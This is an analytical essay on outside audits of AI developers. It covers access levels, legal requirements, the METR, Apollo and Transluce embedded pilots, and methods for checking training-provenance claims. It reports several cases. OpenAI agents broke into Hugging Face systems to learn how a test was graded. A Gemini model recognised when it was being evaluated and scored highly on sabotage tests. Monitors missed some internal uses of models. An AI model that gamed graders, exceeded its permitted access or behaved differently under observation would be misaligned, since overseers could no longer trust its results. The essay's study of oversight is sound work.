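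More access is not always justified. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, access to the model's internals greatly improved lie detection but barely improved estimates of a fairness gap. The access levels are also designed for testing dangerous abilities. Even with AL3 access to the finished model, auditors would need the training records to verify Apollo's claim about training.

### How sure an auditor can be

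Access levels describe what an evaluator receives, while Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confidently outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Length and main evidence | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. Tests of several versions of one system, some internal documents, written statements about training | How that system behaves, with heavy reliance on what the company says. Can catch some errors |
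| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some model internals, samples of training logs and data, staff interviews | Whether a sample of the company's own tests took place as described, and more about its practices as a whole. May still miss fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to the models, with authority to examine any area of concern | The company's overall level of risk, with much more confidence. Can find subtler errors and some deception |
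| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on systems, computing hardware and management | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026, and considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. They recommended at least AAL-1 for advanced models in general and wanted the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon.

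The difference between the two lower levels matters for a company that bases its case for trust on full-cycle control. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts written statements about how the company trained its model. At AAL-2, the auditor can check those statements against samples of the data and logs, but may not detect deception if the company chose the samples to mislead. An honest, competent audit could therefore leave the company's central claim untested.

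An audit can also be right about one part of a company but mislead people about the whole. A company may have a well-protected public product and a riskier internal model with wider permissions. It may change the product's filters or give the model new tools after the audit. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in chat may cause harm as an agent carrying out a long series of actions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, state the assumptions behind their findings, and withdraw a finding when its assumptions no longer hold.

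### Developers' reasons for limiting access

**Trade secrets** are perhaps the most serious objection to deeper access, because evaluators who work with several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that can be explained in a few sentences, such as an improvement to a training algorithm. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much can be copied off them. Technical controls can't stop an evaluator from remembering an algorithm, so the company has to rely on confidentiality agreements, vetting, and waiting periods before the evaluator can work for a competitor.

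Even modest access can reveal more than a company intends. A typical language model's last step converts a list of *d* numbers into scores for all the tokens in its vocabulary, using a fixed table *W*. If an evaluator stacks the scores from many prompts as the rows of a table *Z*, and the lists behind them as the rows of *H*, then

$$Z = HW, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Z) \le d$$

The rank is the number of independent patterns among the rows. It can't exceed *d*, one measure of the model's size, however many prompts the evaluator sends. An evaluator who collects enough full rows of scores can therefore usually work out *d*. In their paper on access levels, Charnock and colleagues cite this kind of reverse engineering as a real risk of sharing token probabilities.

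A thief who copied a model's parameters could run it without the company's safeguards. Giving evaluators fine-tuning access or versions with weaker safeguards is also risky, since a dishonest evaluator could misuse them or leak ways around the company's filters. Proposed protections include accounts that expire automatically, records of everything an evaluator does, and access only to what each task requires. Cryptographic tools might one day let an evaluator run calculations on data without seeing it, but they are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models.

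Embedding evaluators on site is a more practical answer for now. They work inside the developer with much the same access as its staff, and the company can supervise their work, separate it physically from unrelated projects, and control what leaves the building. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that on-site work protects sensitive systems better than remote testing but may put trade secrets at greater risk, because an evaluator in the office will see and overhear more.

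**User privacy** matters most when an audit draws on real conversations. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. This exception seems a reasonable compromise for Apollo's claims, because the evidence about training and internal use comes largely from the company's own work. The exception would limit an auditor more when checking how a model treats the public.

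Staff time is a smaller but real objection. Employees have to prepare documents, answer questions, supervise visitors and negotiate each contract from scratch. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would reduce the burden. A continuous audit takes more work in total than a single visit, but the evaluators would not have to relearn the company's systems each time.

Developers may also fear that an audit will find something embarrassing or legally damaging. The letter allows a company to remove material from a report for a limited time, but only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Those grounds are broad enough for a company to abuse. The paper on embedded assessments adds a useful safeguard by having the evaluator keep editorial control and tell readers whether any removal affects the conclusions. The letter also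 says that evaluators should not accept payment that depends on what they find, and should be free to speak directly to the company's board.

### The shortage of things to audit against

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies risks from advanced AI, argued in September 2026 that auditors have few settled claims or measures to audit against. Even with an office, a staff account and every log, an evaluator could lack an agreed way to decide whether the company had passed.

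Supporters of audits accept much of this. Brundage and colleagues say that audits need meaningful standards and strong incentives to meet them. Apollo Research admits that even with perfect access, it is unclear how to test correctly for a model that is hiding its goals. No one knows, either, how many times a developer can adjust training in response to bad behaviour before the adjustments teach the model merely to appear well behaved. An auditor checking the claim about training could therefore document every adjustment and still not know whether there had been too many.

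The objection is weaker for narrow factual claims. An auditor doesn't need an agreed measure of alignment to check whether a monitor covers every internal agent, or whether a company ran the tests it described. For the harder claims, Apollo proposes that evaluators and developers develop methods together using old training runs, whose secrets are now less valuable. They could also compare two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, so the developer would need to share only the data used between them. Waiting for settled measures before granting access would probably delay both, because outsiders can't develop methods for records they have never seen.

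### What the law requires

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement among the American states. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audit clause, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires a company to hire a third party to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include publishing a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks.

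This is an audit in the strict sense, because the auditor checks the company against a written document. But the clause doesn't mention parameters or training records. An auditor might need some of them to check a particular promise in the framework, so a company that publishes specific promises faces a more thorough audit than one that publishes vague ones. Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

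New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). According to the same article, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published frameworks, whistleblower protections, and incident reports within 15 days. Neither law requires an annual independent audit or gives an outside auditor a right to see parameters or training records. However, companies must publish statements under both laws, which an auditor could check if the company agreed.

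The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk on a very large scale. The code also calls for "appropriate" access to the model, information and time.

The code doesn't explain what "appropriate" means in practice, except that it may be best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. In their paper on access levels, Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On that reading, a company could sometimes satisfy the code by giving an evaluator little more than inputs and outputs. The code is more specific about a company's own evaluators. Apollo Research notes that adequate access for them includes written reasoning,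 activations and gradients where appropriate, and it wants outsiders to receive the equivalent. An outside evaluator can therefore make a good case for seeing some internals, but the code gives no definite right to the parameters or the full training records.

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in the United States Congress, so it gives auditors no rights yet. The broadest offers of access are voluntary. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators, but each company can still decide which records those evaluators see.

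## What outside auditors have been allowed to see, and what they found

METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's July break-in, had argued since January 2025 that testing a model just before its release is not enough. Apollo Research cites METR's May 2026 frontier risk report for the point that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model itself. For example, even a perfect test of a model would not reveal that the company's monitors miss some of the model's internal uses. METR needs access to the company's internal operations to check that, and over the following months OpenAI and Anthropic each gave it access on different terms.

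METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Its money comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the British AI Security Institute.

### Tests before a release

OpenAI described the older arrangement with outside assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company gave assessors early checkpoints, and sometimes versions with fewer safeguards or access to the model's written reasoning. It offered to pay all of them, though some declined, and no payment depended on the results. Assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published.

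The contract extracts that OpenAI released with this account treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with anything an assessor discovered by using those models. One extract also makes the contract's terms confidential, so an assessor who signed that contract could not freely disclose the limits on its work.

Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists the pre-release assessments Apollo has carried out since August 2024. Many of the recent verdicts are comparisons. For example, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend) than the baseline models. That entry is dated 9 July 2026, two days before OpenAI's agents began running commands at Hugging Face. The verdict could still be right, because Apollo was assessing a release, not the hacking tests under way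 inside the company. But anyone who read it as a judgement on OpenAI's safety in general would have been badly misled.

Better-behaved models have not made these assessments easier. In October 2026, Apollo found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors, but it also mentioned much more often that it was being tested, which reduced Apollo's confidence in the improvement. When asked whether it was in an evaluation, it greeted the evaluators who would be reading its reasoning. It scored above the human baselines and close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, so those tests could no longer set much of an upper limit on its ability. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

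### Six days at OpenAI

In METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three researchers had six days, or 18 working days in total, to cover about 1,200 agents. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to redact the report. IT之家 reports that the researchers read thousands of logs on laptops that OpenAI supplied.

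From the logs, METR could count the agents that used the message board and those that joined the attack. It also concluded that the agents were trying to learn how the evaluation was scored more than to steal the answers. This fits OpenAI's own explanation, that many agents already had the answers but were guarding against a stricter grader. The public therefore doesn't have to rely only on OpenAI's reading of the records.

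The agreement about motive is weaker evidence than the counts, because both readings rely on what the agents wrote. Anthropic had to withdraw a similar inference about Claude after it restarted the model from partway through an incident and altered the evidence the model saw. METR could not run that kind of experiment because it had no access to the main model. It could establish what the agents did and what reasons they gave, but it could not test whether they would have stopped if, for example, they had known how the grader worked.

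### The September pledges

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, and his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is a weaker promise than Altman's, because a company could keep it without giving outsiders employee-like access.

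Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a six-person METR team had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic gave the team company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment staff, and encouraged employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It does not pay METR for the work. Anthropic also named two other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said it was in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face.

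Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and "what the company itself understands". That would be a large advance on a three-day test, but an evaluator who closed the gap completely would still understand Claude only as well as Anthropic does.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners work for a public authority that can demand records and order changes, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Critics quoted by IT之家 worry about conflicts of interest, point to the auditing industry's own failures, and want stronger government regulation. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to look well supervised in October, when it was preparing to sell shares and devoted much of its investor presentation to safety.

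Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Embedded work is hard to repeat. Another laboratory can download an open-weight model and check a published result, but it would need Anthropic's permission to repeat what METR did in Anthropic's office.

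### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR describes it as a report on Anthropic using AI to significantly speed up model development. The report alarmed some people in the field, who fear that leading companies are close to having AI build more powerful AI without human help.

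METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that confidential details could help competitors develop AI faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic had presented narrower redaction terms in October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the company's promise that it could not veto METR's publications. It could require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information.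 In the November assessment, however, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing evidence.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible in this case, because evidence about what speeds up AI research would help competitors speed up their own. With the redactions, though, readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of trusting Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR doesn't sell Claude, but nobody outside can check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions.

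In a passage left unredacted, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about how to put it together. More access had brought METR closer to Anthropic's position but had not removed this uncertainty.

### OpenAI's four agreements

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began in September by publishing four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers often allow companies such a delay because attackers could use an unrepaired flaw. The case for a delay is weaker when the finding is that a company misjudged its own model, since there may be nothing for an attacker to use.

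The agreements followed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026. Their scopes differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it is to examine | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, conversations with researchers |
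| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | A sample of checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety documents |
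| Goodfire | How to monitor, debug and align training runs | The models' internals |

OpenAI chose the run. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR would set its own priorities within that run, including a search for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors had missed. The largest run seems a sensible choice for a first assessment, although the summer's message boards showed that trouble can begin where a company isn't watching.

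Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire reportedly declined to sell itself to OpenAI for more than $5 billion because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. A firm in that position can do excellent research inside OpenAI, but readers would want a more detached assessor to judge whether OpenAI's models are safe.

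Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December. They accept no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI approves each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

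Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will have access to at least one. If it found that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but miss deception in the internal one, the board committee would receive the full finding in the unredacted report, but the public would read only the part about released models. This gap is serious because models may have wider permissions inside the company than outside it.

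These terms are still much more open than those in the 2025 contract extracts, which made the terms of the agreement confidential. Apollo Research said its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work was essential to its own pilot. It plans two reports, one on the incentives that training created and one on tests, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it supports a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

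Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and, in his view, the four groups were good choices, but he judged that it did not keep Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, and Mowshowitz considers that plausible.

### Talking to employees

Auditors learn a great deal from the people who built a model, so the rules on talking to them matter almost as much as the rules on access to records. Logs show that a team changed a reward on a certain day, for example, but an engineer may be the only person who remembers why.

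Apollo can't publish information from employee conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this or look for the gap in the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks, but it makes reasons and doubts that staff never wrote down harder to report than events that leave a trace in the logs.

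Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not already approved. Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

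A dispute over dismissals at OpenAI has made work with outside auditors more sensitive. In autumn 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the company's oversight bodies after OpenAI had fired them from its safety and alignment staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo. They said they had acted within the company's working norms and had not been the source of a leak to the press. They fear that colleagues will now be afraid to work closely with outside experts. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, employees will probably tell outsiders less if they are unsure what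 they are allowed to say.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Within three weeks of the announcement of Apollo's pilot, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed over its scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had taken the "full scope" of the assessment to mean "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence a decision while discussions continued. Both statements appear in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

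Meinke described the *full* scope and Chen the *initial* access, so the two statements do not fully contradict each other, and part of the dispute may be about whether Apollo would get more later. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with this, because OpenAI promised "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the first of two stages. But OpenAI also referred to models and checkpoints in the plural, and to monitoring systems and flagged behaviours, which is hard to reconcile with access limited to one part of one model's training. Chen's quoted reply does not specify what access OpenAI did intend to give.

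Nightingale sided with Apollo. In a memo that Faisal quotes, it argued that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced, that the announcement already fell short of Altman's pledge, and that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, answered more generally that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. Apollo had earlier said that even the original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The two sides were still talking in early December.

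If Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale's objection seems right. Apollo set out to check four claims about subversion, including that training gave the model no incentive for it and that the model never attempted it during internal use. An auditor who saw only one part of training could refute the first of these claims by finding a bad incentive there. But finding none would be little evidence about the rest of training and no evidence about internal use, so the auditor could not confirm either claim.

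The dispute also matters for the argument over regulation. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the American government lacks the expertise to evaluate leading models, and has offered third-party assessments instead. The quality of those assessments is limited by the access each company decides to give. The public did learn of the disagreement within weeks, however, because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe its limits.

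### Finding faults and checking understanding

An auditor can find a fault without learning whether the developer understands its model. For example, METR's August investigation answered questions about what OpenAI's agents had done. To check the developer's understanding, an auditor needs either a prediction the developer recorded before it knew the result or an explanation the auditor can test.

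In 2025, OpenAI tried to find out the worst an attacker could do by fine-tuning its open-weight model, gpt-oss, for biological or computer attacks. It ran the experiments itself and asked outside assessors to examine its methods. Over several weeks, the assessors saw transcripts and details of the fine-tuning. OpenAI changed its process in response to their recommendations, recording which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others. The assessors checked how OpenAI reached its forecast of what attackers could do, but they did not find out whether the forecast was correct.

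Transluce's pilot could go further, because it examines whether OpenAI's tests measure what OpenAI thinks they do. If an internal test detects deception in 1% of cases and Transluce's methods detect it in 10% of comparable cases, OpenAI has misjudged its model, even if it has complete training records.

METR's assessment of the reinforcement learning run could give a rough measure of how much misbehaviour OpenAI already knew about. Suppose METR finds 20 kinds of misbehaviour and OpenAI had already recorded 15 of them. If METR searched independently, this suggests that OpenAI knew about roughly three quarters of the kinds that such a search can find. The estimate would be too high if METR started from OpenAI's monitoring records, because METR would mostly find what those monitors had caught. Sampling ordinary transcripts at random would make the comparison fairer. The estimate would still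 not cover faults that both groups tend to miss, or show whether OpenAI knew what caused the faults it had recorded.

Explanations of why a model behaves as it does are harder to check. Apollo's plan to examine training incentives is the best attempt among these pilots, since it would compare such an explanation with records of what training rewarded. A narrow scope would also weaken this part the most, because an auditor who receives records from only one stage of training cannot rule out a cause in another, or tell whether a developer that offers a confident explanation has checked the other stages.

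The missing Slack messages could also contain good evidence of understanding, such as an engineer predicting before a test that a new reward will make the model cheat. An explanation written after the incident is much weaker evidence, because by then everyone knows what happened. OpenAI could give assessors its Slack messages without sharing the model's parameters, but they also contain the secrets and private remarks that companies are most reluctant to show outsiders. An embedded evaluator could avoid much of that difficulty by asking the developer's staff to write down their predictions before the next test.

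## Checking a developer's account of how a model was made

An embedded evaluator who receives training records still has to decide whether to believe them, because the developer wrote the logs, chose which files to hand over and described the data. The claim "we trained this model ourselves, on this data" also means that the parameters started out random, the training used the stated text, and no other company's model served as a teacher. A record can settle one of these points without settling the others.

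### Microsoft's "clean" data

Microsoft's case for training from scratch depends on knowing what shaped the model, so its account of the data matters more than most companies' do. Taken literally, two claims it made at the launch of MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026 don't match its own technical report. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, told a developer conference that the model had a "clean, and commercially licensed data lineage" and "absolutely zero distillation", according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Targets Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model*.

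In that report, Microsoft AI describes the pretraining data as a mix of licensed and publicly available text. Its crawler fetched about 1.2 trillion web pages. Filters for policy violations, adult content and blocked sites left 794 billion, and removing duplicates left about 190 billion. The company added 24.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It then filtered both collections for quality, which left about 7.4 billion general web pages in English.

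*Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* points out that Common Crawl's terms grant no rights to the content it stores. Microsoft says it respects site owners' instructions not to collect their pages, but an owner doesn't grant a licence by not objecting. The company does have agreements with publishers and other suppliers. But *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* (Bouchard, 2026) reports that more than half of the final mix was code, and Microsoft took most of its code from public GitHub repositories. Commercial licences therefore can't have covered all of the data and probably didn't cover most of it, though copyright law may not have required them.

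The claim about distillation has a similar problem, because Microsoft did distil its own models. It trained the combined model on the written reasoning of the three specialists. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) adds that internal models served as teachers for mathematics, science and software engineering, and that the company used "an internal safety-tuned model" to distil safety reasoning. The written claim covers only other companies' models, but Suleyman left out that limit when he said "absolutely zero". Even so, Bouchard had read nothing more transparent from a major laboratory that year than the technical report.

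Microsoft used two of Alibaba's Qwen models to help choose the training data for MAI-Thinking-1. A small one converted every web page into a list of numbers, which Microsoft's classifiers used to judge quality, and a larger one scored pages about code. Neither wrote any of the training text. The data summary lists MAI-Thinking-1's dependencies as "N/A". That may be fair if a dependency means inherited parameters, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know which other models had shaped this one.

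Some AI-written text probably got in as well. Microsoft scored pages with its own detector, inspected suspicious sites by hand and removed those with a lot of AI-generated content, but it claims only to have made "an effort" to remove such text. If 1% of those 7.4 billion English pages were still AI-written, that would be 74 million pages, some of them produced by competitors' models.

Microsoft also calls its data "traceable", but outsiders can't trace it because the company withholds the full list of datasets and suppliers for privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons, and its supply contracts are confidential. The published documents also appear inconsistent. The technical report gives March 2026 as the latest cut-off for any pretraining source, while the data summary mentions data collected as late as July, a month after the model's release. Microsoft may have trained the August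 version further, or someone may have filled in the form wrongly. The summary also lists images among the public data, although it marks the model as trained on text alone.

An auditor with access to the supplier contracts and the data pipeline could resolve most of this in a few days. Checking the claim that the developer used no other company's model as a teacher would take longer, because the auditor would have to establish that something never happened.

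### South Korea's test of independence

In South Korea, public support for companies depended on a similar question. The Ministry of Science and ICT was funding five consortia to build a national model, and its rules excluded models made by fine-tuning a foreign one. The ministry planned to eliminate one consortium in January 2026.

In an analysis published on 1 January, Seok-hyun Ko, head of the start-up Sionic AI, accused Upstage, one of the five, of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The main evidence was that one set of parameters in the two models had a similarity score of 0.99 out of 1.

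Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, responded the next day by showing training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, while some 2,000 more watched online, Digital Today reports. Kim argued that the parameters Ko had compared were about 0.0004% of the model and that unrelated models also score highly on that measure. Solar's tokeniser had a vocabulary of 196,000 entries and GLM's had about 150,000, with about 80,000 in common. Kim put this overlap at 41% of Solar's vocabulary and said that tokenisers from the same family usually share more than 70%.

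Nobody could rule out forged logs at the briefing. But Upstage had only a day to prepare, which is far too little time to train a model of 100 billion parameters or to invent a convincing history for one. Ko apologised soon afterwards, according to Digital Today. SK Telecom, another entrant, faced criticism that its model resembled one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It replied that the similarity was in the code for running the model and was unrelated to how the company had trained it.

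The ministry announced its decision on 15 January. According to Digital Today, ten outside experts had reviewed each team's technical report and training logs. Teams could use open-source designs, but at a minimum they had to start from freshly initialised parameters and do the training themselves. Upstage and SK Telecom met this condition. The experts criticised how both companies had credited other people's work, but treated this as an ethical shortcoming rather than a technical failure.

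The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the ministry eliminated two teams instead of one. NC AI had low scores. Naver Cloud passed the benchmarks but failed the test of independence because of its model's encoders, the components that turn video and audio into numbers the language model can process. Naver had taken the encoders' parameters from an open model and kept them frozen, without further training. Venture Square identifies the vision encoder as Alibaba's Qwen. Naver argued that it had itself built the parts responsible for reasoning and that the encoder was a proven external module. After the evaluation, it added that it had encoders of its own.

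Naver had stated this in its technical report, according to the ministry's answers in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), so the experts didn't need any forensic work to find it. The ministry had good reason to enforce its rule, but when a company loses public support over something it disclosed, others have a reason to disclose less. Officials promised clearer standards, with scores that reflect how much of the training a team did itself.

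In the August round, an American data company, AfterQuery, had reportedly offered entrants data and methods for raising their scores on particular benchmarks. The ministry said that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had found no sign of systematic memorisation. *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야* (서, 2026) quotes an industry source who objected that the firm sees only a model's outputs, which can't establish what data a team used. The experts checked independence again in that round, and the ministry had raised the points for independence and usefulness from 10 to 15 (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*).

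### Comparing two models' parameters

Ko's analysis used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The analysis compared the scale parameters of LayerNorm, a step that keeps the numbers inside a model within a manageable range. These parameters usually start at 1 and stay positive, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction.

Take the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9). One rises where the other falls, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99. The remedy is to subtract each list's average first, which gives the Pearson correlation:

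$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

After subtraction the lists become (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), and *r* is −1. The patterns are exact opposites.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* applied this correction to the original accusation. It also compared GLM with INTELLECT-3, which another company openly fine-tuned from GLM, and with Microsoft's unrelated Phi model.

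| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The first figure for Solar and GLM is an average over all the layers; the most similar layer reached 0.99, the figure cited in the accusation. INTELLECT-3's makers had changed more than 90% of these values in the first few layers, but so slightly that the correlation was still about 1. In case Upstage had rearranged the layers, the analysis also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM and found no match.

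Sionic AI cautions that these parameters can't settle the question by themselves. A dishonest developer could also disguise a copied model by reordering its units, or by rescaling its parameters in ways that cancel out. Either change can make a simple comparison fail without changing the model's answers. Sionic AI recommends more robust methods, such as REEF, which compares how two models represent the same inputs.

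Comparing parameters takes little compute, and researchers have done it on models of 100 billion parameters. A strong match is good evidence of shared ancestry, but the lack of a match is weaker evidence against it, because the auditor needs the right parent model to compare against and has to trust that the developer supplied the real parameters. The method also misses distillation, because a model that starts from random parameters and learns from another model's answers will have different parameters from that model. Even a perfect comparison with every rival model therefore could not confirm Microsoft's claim.

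### Looking for traces of the training order

A model tends to predict text it was trained on late slightly better than text it was trained on early. Suppose a developer shuffled its training documents at random and recorded the order. If another company secretly fine-tunes that model, the copy will still be slightly better at predicting the later documents.

To test for this, an investigator samples the documents, records each one's position in the original run, and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each text. The investigator then calculates the correlation between position and probability. Some documents are easier to predict than others, but a random shuffle spreads the easy ones evenly through the run, so an unrelated model should not systematically assign higher probabilities to later documents. The investigator can reshuffle the recorded positions many times and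 count how often chance alone gives a correlation as strong as the real one.

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of an unrelated model producing so strong a correlation was around one in 100 million or less. The test uses only the probabilities the suspect model assigns to text, not its parameters, and involves no training. Most of the computation goes into running the suspect model on a large number of documents.

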